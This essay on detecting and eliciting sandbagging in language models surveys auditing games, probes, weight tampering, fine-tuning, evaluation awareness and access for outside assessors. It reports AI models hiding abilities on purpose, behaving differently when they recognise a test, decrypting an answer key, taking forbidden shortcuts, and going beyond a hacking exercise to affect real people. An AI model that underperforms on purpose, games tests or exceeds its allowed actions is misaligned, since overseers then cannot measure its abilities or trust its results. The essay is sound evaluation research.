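After the game, when Taylor and colleagues knew which models were sandbagging, they tried several other methods, including adding noise to the weights. Noise gave an average improvement ratio of 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant, but individual results varied so much that a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify only about 60% of cases correctly. Noise had worked much better on models they had only told to underperform, roughly doubling their scores.

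The researchers also tested probes, which are small programs that read a model's activations and estimate whether it is being deceptive. During the game, a probe had correctly given Cedar high scores on many tasks, but the blue team didn't rely on it, partly because similar probes also reacted to harmless habits in other models. After the game, the researchers built new probes using examples of a model following instructions to underperform. The new probes did about as well as the old ones. They mostly gave Cedar higher scores when it was sandbagging than when it had its password, but their scores didn't distinguish the two conditions in Oak.

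Asking a model whether it is sandbagging isn't conclusive either. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that the ordinary 70-billion-weight Llama that the red team used to build both Cedar and Oak falsely confessed on three of 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. A smaller Llama falsely confessed on six. Three ordinary models from other developers gave no false confessions, so a confession is stronger evidence from some models than from others.

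### Elicitation without detection

The game suggests that removing sandbagging can be easier than detecting it. Elicitation succeeds if no model is left underperforming, and it doesn't matter if a benign model improves too. A tester trying to detect sandbagging must also avoid accusing benign models, so taking that same improvement as a sign of sandbagging would cause a false alarm.

False alarms matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and that training on one demonstration produces a large gain in 90% of them but also in 20% of the benign models. Then 18 sandbagging models and 196 benign ones will show a large gain, so only about 8% of the models with large gains were sandbagging. The training would still have elicited withheld ability from 18 of the 20 sandbagging models.

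The table brings the checks together. Several explanations can be true at once, so each pattern only makes one of them more likely.

| Pattern of results | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| The gain disappears on new questions | Luck in choosing the best of many tries |
| The gain disappears when the scorer accepts other answer formats | A change of format |
| The model mostly gives the most common answer | A better guessing habit |
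| Removing random parts from the same layers works as well | A general effect of damage |
| The score rises just as much when the model is doing its best | Removal of something that interfered with the task |
| One task improves and another gets worse | A trade-off between tasks |
| The gain needs many training examples, or a demonstration that contains the answer | New learning |
| The original score is far below chance, even counting only valid answers | Avoidance of answers the model knows |
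| The gain survives on new questions, but no ordinary prompt brings out the ability | A latent ability, with no evidence yet of withholding |
| The gain survives on new questions, honest performance hardly changes, and an equally helpful prompt brings out the ability unaided | A withheld ability |
| Nothing raises the score | An absent ability, or suppression that the methods failed to remove |

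## What should capability evaluations do about suppressed abilities?

Once a tester has raised a model's score, someone has to decide whether to use the original score or the higher one. That decision can determine whether a developer releases the model and with what precautions.

### What a score decides

The largest developers have published safety frameworks that tie levels of dangerous ability to precautions. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places them between the two levels, with some uncertainty. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has extra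 safeguards that block risky requests. OpenAI calls its levels "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", with alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches one.

An ordinary test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that solves 30% of the problems with one prompt might solve more with another. Nobody can try every possible prompt, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² prompts of just 20 tokens.

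Even treating a score as a lower bound on an ability assumes that the model used that ability to get the score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answer key, which takes a different skill from the one the test was meant to measure.

A test can also be too easy to show the limit of a model's ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability from the results. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this conclusion partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

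### Altering the model to test it

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should alter a model's weights or activations as well as its prompts. They borrow the engineering principle that a building should withstand more than its normal load. If a model still can't do something dangerous after testers tamper with it, users are less likely to find a prompt that makes it do so.

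To test this, they used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology, and saved versions at several stages of training. Adding one model from earlier work gave them 65. They attacked each with five kinds of prompt search and six kinds of tampering, including pruning and brief fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on four-option biology questions for the original model and four of the unlearned ones.

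| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM, another unlearning method | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit-breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR, designed to resist tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% |

If tested only with prompts, the circuit-broken model would have appeared to know almost nothing about biology. The TAR model resisted tampering much better but could barely write fluently.

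Fine-tuning might have taught the model some biology, but it used at most 128 examples, and no tampering attack raised the original model's score by more than one point, so most of the gains probably came from recovered knowledge.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Adding tampering results to those of other prompt attacks also helped predict how well a prompt attack would do, raising the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83.

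This is good evidence that tampering gives a more cautious estimate than prompting, at least for models derived from Llama 3 8B. But tampering doesn't give a true upper bound, a score that no method could exceed, because a better method may always turn up later. A prompt got 75% from the original model when tampering got only 71%, and the institute's attack beat fine-tuning on five models. Fine-tuning also recovered little from the circuit-broken locked models that Le and colleagues built.

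A model's score after tampering can also be too high if fine-tuning teaches it something new. Le and colleagues call tampering results "upper-bound estimates", but "cautious estimates" would be more accurate.

### Choosing a method

The options differ in what they require and how they fail.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Risk of a false alarm | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and tools | Ordinary use | Low, but skilled work adds up | High, since honest models improve too | Misses well-made locks |
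| A version trained without refusals | The developer must supply it | Low if it already exists | Low for open refusals | Leaves silent underperformance in place |
| A few correct demonstrations | Fine-tuning | Low | Moderate, since training can teach or repair | Demonstrations from the wrong task |
| Training from weak supervision | Full training | High | Moderate to high, for the same reason | A model that can recognise training |
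| Noise | Weights | Low to moderate | High if the tester reports the best copy | Most trained locks |
| Ablation and targeted edits | Activations, often with honest examples | Low once the tools exist | Moderate, since the edit may remove interference | Circuit-breaking, or an edit to the wrong value |
| Suppressing the sense of being tested | Prompts or activations | Low | High if behaviour is mistaken for ability | Underperformance with another cause |

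Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse is the obvious first step in evaluating dangerous capabilities, but it isn't enough. Taylor and colleagues found that training models not to refuse neither removed sandbagging nor revealed it. They also warn that this training may cause sandbagging if a model learns to give poor answers instead of refusing openly.

"Auditing Games for Sandbagging" recommends that developers train the model on the same kind of task they are testing. In the paper's auditing game, a single correct demonstration was enough to bring out the hidden ability. But somebody has to write that demonstration, which gets harder as models take on work that the tester can't do or even check.

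Emil Ryd and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on difficult problems, then tried to restore their ability using only a weaker supervisor. Training the models to imitate the weaker supervisor's imperfect answers disrupted the underperformance, and reinforcement learning then brought their performance back up. Reinforcement learning alone was unreliable because the models tended to learn how to earn higher scores from the weaker supervisor without doing better work.

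Bad examples can help because the strong model already has the skill, so the examples don't have to contain it. They only have to disrupt the policy of hiding it, so that the model sometimes produces a good answer for reinforcement learning to reward. In earlier work on password-locked models, reinforcement learning failed when the locked model's answers were so poor that there was almost nothing to reward.

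The method depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. Otherwise it could do well in training and underperform again afterwards. A tester also needs at least a few problems with known solutions to check that the weak judge isn't giving higher marks to worse answers.

A developer that has correct solutions should first fine-tune the model on a few of them. Noise and ablation are worth adding when the tester has the weights, since they require few resources and less labelled data than fine-tuning.

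Some suppression happens outside the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in which a separate safeguard flagged some questions. Testers using the programming interface got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Neither choice measures whether Fable 5 could answer the flagged questions. To measure that, the developer has to switch off the safeguard, which ablating Fable 5 would leave in place.

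### When a model recognises a test

A model might also underperform because it recognises that somebody is testing it. A tester can try to suppress this recognition, but most research on doing so has measured changes in behaviour, such as cheating, rather than in ability.

Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it thought it was being evaluated. Adding a vector to its activations then made it behave as if it were in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They built the vector from the model as it was before this training, so a tester might not need to know how a model came to treat tests differently. But the vector only changed whether the model wrote type hints, which it could do all along.

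Changing the prompt may work better than changing the activations. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers used a model that produced a marker more often when it thought it was in a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. Using vectors to change the activations worked less well than prompting.

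Anthropic reported a similar effect in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing internal signs of evaluation awareness made the model misbehave more often in some tests. Mythos 5.2, the newest version of Mythos, seems to recognise tests more than its predecessors. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of behavioural audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

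peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the size of one such change. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

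Fable 5.2 was equally able to cheat with or without that line, because its weights were the same. But if a scorer mistakenly counted the shortcuts as successes, adding the line would lower the model's score and make it look less capable.

To check for hidden ability, a tester has to give the model problems with checkable answers, suppress its recognition that it is being tested, and see whether it gets more of them right. This would expose models like those Le and colleagues trained to answer wrongly when a prompt suggested an evaluation. If the score doesn't rise, the model may not underperform when it recognises a test, or the edit may have failed to suppress that recognition.

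### What developers and regulators require

Testing a version of the model without refusals is now fairly standard. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the best available tools. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range of one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the campaign's targets were simulated.

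In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging. This is useful evidence, but monitoring mainly catches what shows up in a model's behaviour or written reasoning. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as among the best models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Fine-tuning a model to make it as dangerous as possible is less common. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. It trained the larger model on biology and hacking and found that it still fell short of the "High" threshold. That was the right test, because anyone could retrain the model after its release. Che and colleagues note that Meta reportedly did no such testing before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

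Google DeepMind says in its framework that it tries to give models suitable tools and other aids during tests, since users will build systems that have them. This accounts for much of the ordinary gap between what a model can do alone and what it can do with aids, but tools don't help much if the model is withholding its ability.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that sign its safety chapter agree to use elicitation that minimises the risk of deception during tests, such as sandbagging. The code lists fine-tuning and better tools among the suitable methods, and calls for evaluators to have access, where appropriate, to the model's activations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. But companies decide which methods suit a particular model, so a developer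 could comply without trying ablation or noise.

In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR recommends that testers examine why a model failed and separate real limits from spurious failures, such as a refusal or a mistake that a little more training would fix. This is good practice, but a model that is good at hiding its abilities would make its failures look like real limits.

### What outside assessors can touch

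Outside assessors usually have less access than these methods require. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days of API access and could read the model's reasoning. It also interviewed an Anthropic employee and received answers to a questionnaire and scores on 212 benchmarks. That is enough for careful prompting, but an ordinary API doesn't let assessors remove attention heads.

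Access has widened since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but can require it to remove certain kinds of confidential information. For the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked publication of that review, though it made no redactions.

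Giving assessors more access doesn't mean the public sees more of the evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disagree with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

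OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four outside groups that will work within agreed limits. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will spend four months inside OpenAI checking whether models try to subvert oversight, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

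These projects mostly concern how models behave and how companies manage them. To look for a hidden ability, assessors would need staff time, computing power and permission to change a copy of the model. Earlier versions of the model would also help, because if a version from before safety training could do something that the final version can't, assessors would have a good reason to look for suppression. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version.

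Drawing out a model's full ability can also be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Tests meant to unlock more ability need better containment than ordinary tests.

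### Objections

A damaged model isn't the model the developer plans to release, and the damage may have changed how often it misbehaves. This is a strong objection to using it to predict the released model's misbehavior, but a weaker one to using it to measure ability, because a small edit can't add much knowledge. Developers already accept this reasoning when they test versions without refusals, which they don't release either. Testers do have to check that the edit hasn't broken something else, which is why *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing models under tampering, measures general ability alongside harmfulness.

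Whether anyone could reach the ability in practice is a separate question. Anyone can repeat the edit if the weights are public. Otherwise, an attacker would have to find a prompt that brings out the ability, use a fine-tuning service or steal the weights. Results from Che and colleagues suggest that such prompts exist for some models but recover much less of the ability.

Few outsiders can access the weights, which is a reason for developers to run these tests themselves and let assessors check the work. The most useful methods don't need much computing. Che and colleagues found that tampering took less computing than the best prompt searches.

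The hardest objection to answer is that almost all the evidence comes from models that researchers taught to underperform. In many of these models, the trained behavior is fragile. Some researchers have found that training a model organism to talk like a pirate is often enough to stop it misbehaving, and this worked on replications of Ryd and colleagues' models. If almost any training removes the behavior, we learn little about a clever method from its success. A model that had learned to sandbag on its own might be much harder to unlock.

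Developers can use these methods even if they don't believe their models are sandbagging. Models also underperform because of bad prompts, refusals and formatting errors, and a few correct demonstrations can fix those too. The evidence is good enough to justify checks that take little effort before a release, but not to justify treating a model as safe because it passed them.

### Working through a decision

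Suppose a model scores 30% on 200 four-option questions about hazardous biology. After an intervention it scores 45%, and the developer's framework requires stronger safeguards above 40%.

The difference is larger than it looks, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly, the share it knows is

(score − 25%) / (100% − 25%)

This gives about 7% before the intervention and 27% after it. The threshold corresponds to 20%.

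The tester should first find out how many interventions somebody tried, because the best of 500 independent noisy copies, each with a true score of 30%, would reach about 40% by luck. Suppose the chosen copy scores 45% again on 200 new questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 52%, which still includes the threshold. With the same score on 1,000 new questions, it would run from 42% to 48%, and the tester could be fairly sure that the altered model was above the threshold.

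The tester should then find out where the gain came from, using the usual checks for answer format, guessing habits and the effect of random changes. The tester should also apply the chosen change to a model of similar ability that has no known reason to underperform. If the model was trained on demonstrations, the new questions should not resemble them too closely.

If the original model knew the answers but wrote them in the wrong format, it wasn't sandbagging, but a malicious user could still get the answers. The same is true if a few demonstrations taught it something that an attacker could teach it just as easily. The developer should discount a gain in score only if it comes from luck, a guessing habit or more new training than an attacker could manage.

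The developer also has to know whether the 40% threshold already includes a safety margin. Some thresholds do, because the people who set them expect testers to use ordinary prompts and miss part of the model's ability. Comparing a tampered model's score with such a threshold allows for that missed ability twice. If the developer set the threshold for a model's full ability, 45% is the right score to compare with it, though it may still underestimate that ability.

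If the 45% holds up on 1,000 new questions and the threshold has no such margin, the developer should apply the stronger safeguards, even if nobody can show that the model was withholding anything. With only 200 new questions, I expect a cautious developer would do the same while it tests more. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

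The tester's report should give both scores with their uncertainty, the number of interventions tried, and the questions used to choose between them. It should include the results of the random changes and any loss of general ability. It should also list the methods that failed and those the tester lacked the access to try, because a score that stays at 30% after ten prompting attempts is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than one that stays there after fine-tuning on correct answers.
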